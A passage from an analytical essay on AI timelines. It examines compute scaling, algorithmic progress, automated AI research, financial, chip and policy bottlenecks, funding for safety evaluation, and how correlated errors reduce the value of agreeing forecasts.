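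The evidence for this comes from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the 352 a lot. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the published rules. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from one change of architecture, so the 88% is close to a case study and is weak evidence of how strongly the next innovation will depend on scale. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else since 2023.

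There is also evidence of sizable gains without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on easy benchmarks. At the same compute, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, nearly doubling every year. The smaller gain from recipes fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that recipes improved slowly after the Transformer. The larger gain from data suggests that better data is a route partly separate from compute, though these experiments were small too, and companies now filter and write training text with AI models, which themselves require compute.

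### What happens if compute growth slows?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI agents' time horizons would change if developers lacked the money or chips to keep increasing their compute at the recent rate. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. The research organization METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

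The model has four quantities: the time horizon Y, the compute C for training, the compute E for experiments, and the efficiency of the algorithms A. Two equations connect them:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments, and a positive β means improvements get harder to find as the algorithms get better. The derivation has three steps, in which g is a yearly growth rate.

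1. If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by s%, then g(Y) = s × [g(C) + g(A)].
2. Dividing the second equation by A gives g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, so λ × g(E) = β × g(A), and therefore g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). If A grows faster than that, the bottom outgrows the top and progress slows down again.
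3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute R, then C and E both grow at the rate g(R), which gives the result:

g(Y) = s × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

The time horizon and total compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been constant over that period. If s stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

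An example shows how much depends on the link between compute and algorithms. Say that compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to the historical rate, and that algorithms improve 3.5-fold, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. Now let compute merely double each year:

| | Algorithms improve independently of compute | Algorithms depend on compute, as in the model |
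| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 3.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 9.5 months | 14 months |

If compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress didn't depend on it, the time horizon would still double about every 15 months. In the model, however, progress would slow toward zero.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. In this forecast, agents reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay is longer at 80% reliability, seven years, because agents would reach that milestone later and more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

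Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The curve flattened somewhat at the top. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

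Moreover, this test covers only how compute affects the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. It doesn't test the second equation, which assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. That assumption rules out AI speeding up progress by doing the research without more compute. The historical trends can't confirm the assumption either, because when compute, staff and algorithms all grow steadily for six years, the data look the same whichever of them is driving the others. An appendix to the paper adds researchers as another input, and progress then slows in proportion to compute only if the growth of research labor slows as well.

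The time-horizon trend has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, reports that METR now estimates one doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. The supply of AI chips doesn't seem to have sped up as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3 times a year, and notes that there is little data on the training compute of individual models since 2024. So the forecast dates of 2029 and 2033 are probably both too late. The faster trend also weakens the case for a constant ratio between time-horizon growth and compute growth, which the forecast depends on, but it doesn't refute the claim that a slowdown in compute would slow everything else.

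Newer figures are harder to interpret. The title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Benchmarks can also differ greatly from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of AI performance on their own internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A forecast that agents will do month-long benchmark tasks in a given year could therefore be right even if agents at these companies still fail at most month-long projects.

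### Could AI speed up research without more compute?

A route that doesn't need more compute would add a lot to the disjunctive argument. In the earlier example, adding one with only a 20% chance of success would raise the total probability from 52.5% for the three chip-dependent routes to 62%, above the 60% limit set by the chip supply.

The main candidate is AI that does AI research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI finds better algorithms, and the loop could in theory keep accelerating on the chips that already exist. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and define it as one that needs no growth in compute, human labor or other outside inputs. It happens if:

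return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If the product of the three is above one, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. If it is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process eventually fades, although it can still add to progress from other sources.

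Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the terms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their scale, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

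The recent figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which is 9% per point over the 16 points. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold speed-up.

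Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point probably grew during that time, so the current value could be higher. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold relies on estimates of algorithmic progress from years when compute was growing quickly. If many algorithms work better at larger scale, those estimates are too high for a world with constant compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year at small scale. Using a factor of 1.5 instead of 3 lowers the return to research from 1 to 0.37 and raises the threshold from 15% to about 42%.

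That is probably too pessimistic, because a company doing automated research would not be working with tiny models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the bias is small if companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's. In Davidson's invented example, a company triples its training compute, and its new algorithms appear about three times as efficient as the old ones, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the old compute budget. Putting 2.5 into Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 18%. Companies could settle this by publishing the efficiency gains they measure at both the old and new budgets. Until they do, the threshold could be anywhere from slightly above 15% to far above it, and the estimated 9% is below that whole range.

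Cunningham and colleagues also question whether algorithms must favor large scale. In an extreme case, capability would equal min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add no capability unless compute also grows. Gundlach and colleagues' results might mean that AI works a bit like this. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing and work at that scale was rewarded. If so, the dependence on compute is partly a result of the compute boom and might fade if the boom ended. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. No one has tested this idea directly yet. Patel and Han's gains at a fixed budget are consistent with it, but most of those gains came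 from data.

Automated research needs a great deal of existing compute, even if it doesn't need more. Both the AI researchers and their experiments run on chips. About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If smarter AI can't make up for a lack of experiments, further gains in capability will help research less and less, and the feedback loop will weaken. An earlier attempt to measure how well research labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

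Agents may also run out of easy improvements. When METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors made slower progress, but their returns diminished less.

Automated research is only partly an independent route. It could succeed if the chip supply stopped growing, but a war or a ban that took away the existing data centers would stop it along with the other routes. AI experts in a 2025 METR study gave a 20% chance to a speed-up of this general kind, in which effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of general forecasting, gave it 8%.

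### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

New data from OpenAI may be the first sign that progress is outpacing compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The factor depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

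Whether more compute alone can explain loss falling seven times as fast depends on how quickly OpenAI's pretraining compute was growing before 2026, which OpenAI hasn't published. In Gundlach and colleagues' curves, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the loss that training can remove. So if compute was growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which is impossible. But if it was growing by just 30% a year, roughly sixfold growth a year would be enough.

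Slow growth before 2026 is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had been available all along. If that is right, the acceleration is a delayed effect of more compute and ordinary human research. gw presents this account as the one other explanations should have to improve on, without claiming to know that it is true.

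Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had more catching up to do. However, the two companies use different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

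Other measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index sped up in early 2026. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. The sample of code is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

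In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Both companies may have sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did a year later. In that case, Anthropic's speed-up would have come from another use of compute rather than from AI improving itself.

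If progress in 2026 needed much less compute than before, the argument that several routes lead to advanced AI becomes stronger, because a chip shortage would block fewer of them. OpenAI could help settle whether it did by publishing how much compute it used to train each of the 13 models. A large jump in compute at the start of 2026 would support gw's explanation. If the newest models reached their much lower loss with similar amounts of compute, the improvement must have come from better algorithms or data, though it would still be unclear how many experiments it took to find them.

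## What would a shortage of money, chips or data do to every route at once?

Every route to advanced AI draws on the same few inputs: money, chips, electricity, data and permission to build. A shortage of money would have the widest effect because money buys the others. It also pays researchers, whose salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. So a shortage of money would affect even a route that needed no new chips.

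### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supply much of the money. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their combined capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

Until 2026, strong cash flow limited how much these companies had to borrow, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of a financial stability report by the US Federal Reserve. But by October 2026, borrowers had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which covers the same report. The $680 billion was about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has sold a 100-year bond,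 according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026).

Seven large technology companies also have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is leases that haven't started. The rest is guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. The total is the most the companies could have to pay over many years, so it isn't comparable with debt.

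Chip makers guarantee the resale value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them, and large companies often buy shares in the same borrowers. If demand for AI is lower than expected and a borrower fails, its guarantor takes a loss and may then have less to spend on its own projects. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, developers, utilities and lenders involved.

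Cunningham and colleagues say that the budgets of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Better models attract more money, which buys more chips and data for the next models. Disappointing models can likewise reduce investment, leaving less money for chips and data, but nobody outside the companies has a credible estimate of how strongly their financing costs respond to progress.

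### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, reached a record on October 6, 2026. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, and investors were already worried about smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. Then the Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors feared limits on data centers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak.

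Shares in Amazon and Alphabet were down only 2–2.5% during the day, while Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was down 9% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was down 12%, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By November 25, an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June high and CoreWeave's bonds yielded nearly 18%, according to 中财网's *AI股早盘暴跌后反弹 债务融资风险成焦点* (2026). Xinhua reported another drop on December 4, which left the Nasdaq about 12% below its record.

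On November 17, while share prices were falling, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year before. Revenue can rise while the share price falls because revenue counts chips already sold, whereas a share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn for years to come. The quarter had also ended in October, before the worst of the decline.

Falling share prices reduce compute only if they make new money so scarce or expensive that companies cancel projects and order fewer chips, and most of the effect would come months or years later. In November, new money had become scarcer or more expensive for some companies than for others. A company that borrows at 18% to buy chips has to earn 18 cents a year on every dollar borrowed just to pay the interest, and the chips may be outdated within a few years. But Anthropic sold shares to the public that same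 month. Just before share prices fell on November 5, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle announced plans to raise over $131 billion more, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

The big four's spending plans had barely moved by late October. Their guidance for the year implied $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. Microsoft did cut its plan by $5 billion, because suppliers delivered capacity late. These plans predate the November fall, so the companies' next quarterly reports will be a much better test.

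Even a real cut in chip purchases would take time to matter, because compute has been growing so fast. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. The next year would then look like this, ignoring better chips and the retirement of old ones:

| Chip purchases over the next year | Growth in total compute |
| --- | --- |
| Continue on trend | 230% |
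| Same as last year | 70% |
| Half of last year's | 35% |
| None | 0% |

A bust would probably slow the growth of compute without reversing it. That would still delay the routes, since capabilities grow more slowly when compute does.

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) includes two other effects. One is adjustment costs, which make it disproportionately expensive to build capacity quickly. A moderate cut in spending might therefore remove less compute than its size suggests, because the most rushed projects buy the least compute per dollar. The other, an optional feature, is uncertainty about how much compute it takes to automate work. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment, which could hold back money for every route even if all of them would work.

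### Chips and power

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but TSMC manufactures most of them, mainly in Taiwan. Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Nearly all the high-speed memory in AI chips comes from three companies.

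Buying from two chip designers protects an AI developer against a flaw in one design, but not against a war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan if both designers have their chips made there. Replacing Taiwan's plants would take years. Even with its experience and usual suppliers, TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and didn't start volume production there until late 2024. China's own chip plants might keep running if Taiwan's stopped, but their technology is less advanced.

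A halt in chip production (the bottom row of the table above) is worse for the routes than a fall in investment, and no amount of money could restart it quickly. Automated research on existing chips would be the main route left.

Electricity is less of a single point of failure because its supply is local. A shortage in Virginia doesn't stop a data center in Texas or Norway, so power shortages are more likely to slow many projects a little than to stop them all. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that this would more than double by 2030. It also warned that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned data centers. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Developers can avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but only a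 few companies make large ones.

### Data

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Unlike chips, text has no dominant supplier whose failure would cut everyone off, though a court ruling on copyright could affect many developers at once.

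A shortage of text mainly threatens the route that relies on larger base models. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and developers can create more of these. Better methods can also get more out of the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most algorithmic progress has come from such methods, in which case data won't be a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. On their reading, filtering pretraining text is a one-time gain, while data for later training stages can keep growing and AI can help make it.

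How far this relaxes the limit depends on the kind of work. Progress could be fast in software, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slower where answers are hard to check. That could leave AI short of doing nearly all intellectual work, even if it far surpasses people in some fields. *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data, so it can't be used to assess this.

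Synthetic data also has a drawback for the disjunctive argument. It makes the routes less vulnerable to a shortage of text but more vulnerable to a shortage of chips, because AI models need compute to produce the data.

### Public policy

A government can interrupt several inputs at once. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 12% of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition had not yet reduced total spending much.

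The midterms raised the prospect of broader limits. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US data center capacity planned for 2028 at risk. If the whole world lost 30% of one year's additions to compute, 3.3-fold growth that year would fall to 2.6-fold. Compute would then be about ten weeks behind, assuming growth returned to its usual rate. The delay would be longer if underlying growth were slower, but never more than about 16 weeks. A pause would have to last several years, or cover much more of the planned capacity, to delay most timelines by a year.

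Policy is the only one of these causes that could easily stop chips already running. A construction pause would not affect existing data centers, and developers could build in other countries. A worldwide ban on training or running the most capable systems would stop all the routes at once, but it would need rival governments to agree, so it is much less likely than a pause in one country.

The events of November also show that the inputs can fail together. Investors expected political limits on construction and sold their shares, which made it harder for weaker companies to raise money. Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) describes months of worry that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction. Forecasters should therefore not treat policy, finance and chips as independent risks.

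### Who pays for the defenses?

Defenses also need money and chips, as well as access to the AI systems they are meant to make safe. Much of the money comes from the companies that build those systems. Their safety teams share a budget with the rest of the company, so a funding crisis would affect both.

Philanthropic money for AI safety has also come from few sources. For years the largest has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook shares. Another source was the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which committed about $160 million in grants within months of its launch, some of it for AI safety. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and many grantees lost funding they were counting on at the same time.

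FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Anthropic had already sold the shares, so it kept the money, and it went on to raise much more from others. Grantees usually have small reserves and nothing to sell to a new investor, so a collapse in funding can hurt defenses more than routes, even when both have the same backer.

Access is similarly concentrated, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and they can't track progress well without company data. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need from AI companies to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. A few companies could fill such gaps, or make them worse by publishing less.

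Several kinds of outside measurement also depend on METR, which measures time horizons, analyzed the 2026 acceleration in pretraining, and helped pay for Cunningham and colleagues' paper. If METR lost its funding or its access, these measurements would all get worse at once.

### Inputs, routes and defenses

The ratings in this table are rough judgments of how much damage the loss of each input would do over about three years:

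| Input lost | Larger training runs | Reinforcement learning and longer thinking | Automated AI research | Safety research and outside evaluation | Time to find a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New investment | severe | moderate | moderate | severe | months, if other investors step in |
| New advanced chips | severe | moderate | slight at first | slight | three years or more |
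| New grid power | moderate | moderate | slight | slight | up to eight years, less with on-site turbines |
| New human-written text | moderate | slight | slight | slight | partly available already |
| Permission to build in the US | moderate | moderate | slight | slight | depends on other countries |
| Permission to run the most capable systems anywhere | total | total | total | moderate | none |

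### An illustrative funding shock

Suppose there is a 25% chance of a funding shock severe enough to hold back compute for several years. The following chances of reaching advanced AI by the end of 2032 are invented, and the routes are independent once it is known whether the shock happens:

| | No shock | Shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger training runs succeed | 35% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning and longer thinking succeed | 30% | 15% |
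| Automated AI research succeeds | 20% | 12% |
| At least one succeeds | 63.6% | 32.7% |

The shock roughly halves the chance that any route succeeds. Weighting the two columns by 75% and 25% gives an overall chance of 55.9%.

A forecaster who averaged each route's chances with and without the shock, then treated the routes as independent, would get 56.9%, only one point too high. The error is small because the shock is fairly unlikely and would not close any route completely. Ignoring the shock altogether would make the estimate almost eight points too high. If the 25% event were instead a worldwide ban that reduced every route's chance to zero, the correct total would be 47.7%, and assuming independence would give 51.4%.

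The example also shows roughly how much the 2026 fall in shares should change a forecast. Each 10-point increase in the chance of a shock lowers the total by about three points. Someone who raised that chance from 25% to 40% after November would lower their forecast from 55.9% to 51.2%.

Suppose that outside evaluation, one of the defenses, fails to catch a dangerous system 20% of the time without a shock and 50% of the time with one, because evaluators have lost staff and access. The chance that advanced AI arrives by 2032 and evaluation fails is then 12.7% without the shock (0.636 × 0.2) and 16.3% with it (0.327 × 0.5). The shock increases the danger even though it roughly halves the chance that advanced AI arrives by then. With these numbers, the shock reduces the danger only if evaluation's failure rate stays below about 39%.

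## Do forecasts that agree count as separate evidence?

Several forecasts put advanced AI around the early 2030s, but their agreement is weak evidence for that date if the same event would make them all wrong. For example, a funding shock like the one above would make every forecast that extrapolates the growth of compute too early.

### What an average gains

Suppose n forecasters each estimate the year when advanced AI will arrive. Their errors average zero, each error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

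Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number, which is how many independent forecasters would be as informative as these n correlated ones:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The argument comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". If r is positive, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many forecasters there are:

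| Error correlation r | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit (1/r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

If ten forecasters are each typically off by 10 years, their average is typically off by 3.2 years when their errors are independent, and by 7.4 years when the correlation between each pair of forecasters' errors (r) is 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of forecasters would only reduce the average's typical error to 7.1 years.

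The formula assumes that the forecasters have no bias in common. If they all tend to be five years early, their average will be too, and the effective number doesn't reflect this. Correlated errors and shared bias both seem to have affected forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the US. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging the models improved accuracy by 34%, whereas averaging unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have improved it by 97%. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, which makes the 14 worth about 1.15 independent models.

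### Three language models and 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured error correlations for three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation was 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77.

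Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the upper limit for any number of models with this correlation. For human forecasters, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

Some of the answers might have been in the models' training data, since the models are newer than many of the questions. To check, Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on answers that leaked to all three models, though this check misses answers that leaked to only one or two and also removes questions that were just easy.

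A bigger problem is that every forecast's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of events that each have a true probability of 30%, and each misses that figure by about 15 points, independently of the other. Both forecasts look far too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors against the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.90.

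The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough estimate of this effect. Their mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models. If that much of the models' error was unavoidable luck, their own mistakes had a correlation of about 0.5, and the three models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. The true correlation could be higher, because the community made avoidable mistakes too, or lower, because it may have had fresher information. Unless the human studies also scored errors against yes-or-no outcomes, comparing their correlations of 0.1–0.3 with the models' 0.77 exaggerates the difference between models and people.

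Human experts don't always differ much either. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list how strongly experts' judgments correlated: 0.60 among managers who forecast a magazine's advertising pages, 0.76–0.79 in medicine and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. Good judgments agree partly because they follow the same facts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with error correlations.

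### Have people started to copy the models?

If human forecasters rely on AI models, their errors will become correlated with the models' errors and with each other's. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after February 1, 2023. The community forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, and the size of the shift had a correlation of 0.20 with the gap to those answers.

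People also move toward the truth as evidence comes in, and so do models trained later. In Spiro's regression, which controlled for movement toward the actual outcome, the community closed only 2.3% of its gap to the models' answers (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). This result is consistent with no influence.

The results are also consistent with some influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 2.3%. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the standard error in the paper implies that about 1,300 would be needed. The second forecast also came only a couple of months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three tested models existed. The null result is therefore almost no evidence about how much forecasters rely on AI in 2026.

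The models may instead have picked up people's mistakes. On questions from before ChatGPT, the average errors of the community and the models across five topics had a correlation of 0.87. On 16 technology questions, both put the chance of "yes" about 25 percentage points too high. If the models learned such mistakes from human writing, an AI forecast that agrees with human forecasts of technology adds little evidence. But the 0.87 correlation is based on only five topics, and on later questions the correlation was −0.28.

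### Newer models

Spiro's models are now old. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 to test GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller OpenAI model that they had trained to forecast. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave similar probabilities, while Grok and the trained model differed more.

Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. It had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They also measured how much the score fell when they excluded one model and chose the best combination from the rest. Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because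 each could largely replace the other.

This supports Spiro's claim that models from different companies can be close substitutes, though the sample is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also shows that some models add more than others. But Aitchison and colleagues measured how much the forecasts differed, not how correlated their errors were, so we can't use their results to calculate the effective number of independent forecasts. In a different task, roughly estimating quantities, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that 30 answers from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

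### The family tree of timeline models

Most quantitative models of AI timelines descend from one idea: estimate how much compute advanced AI needs, then forecast when developers will have it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report asked instead how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. It counted better algorithms as additional compute. Later models kept much of this:

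| Model | Where the compute requirement comes from | Main addition | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors (2020) | comparison with the brain | training compute and better algorithms | 2050 |
| Tom Davidson's takeoff model | same method as biological anchors | AI speeds up AI research | 2040 at first |
| GATE (2025) | same method as biological anchors | investment and economic growth | 2034 |
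| AI Futures model (2025) | METR's time horizons | AI's skill at choosing research directions | 2032, for superhuman coding only |

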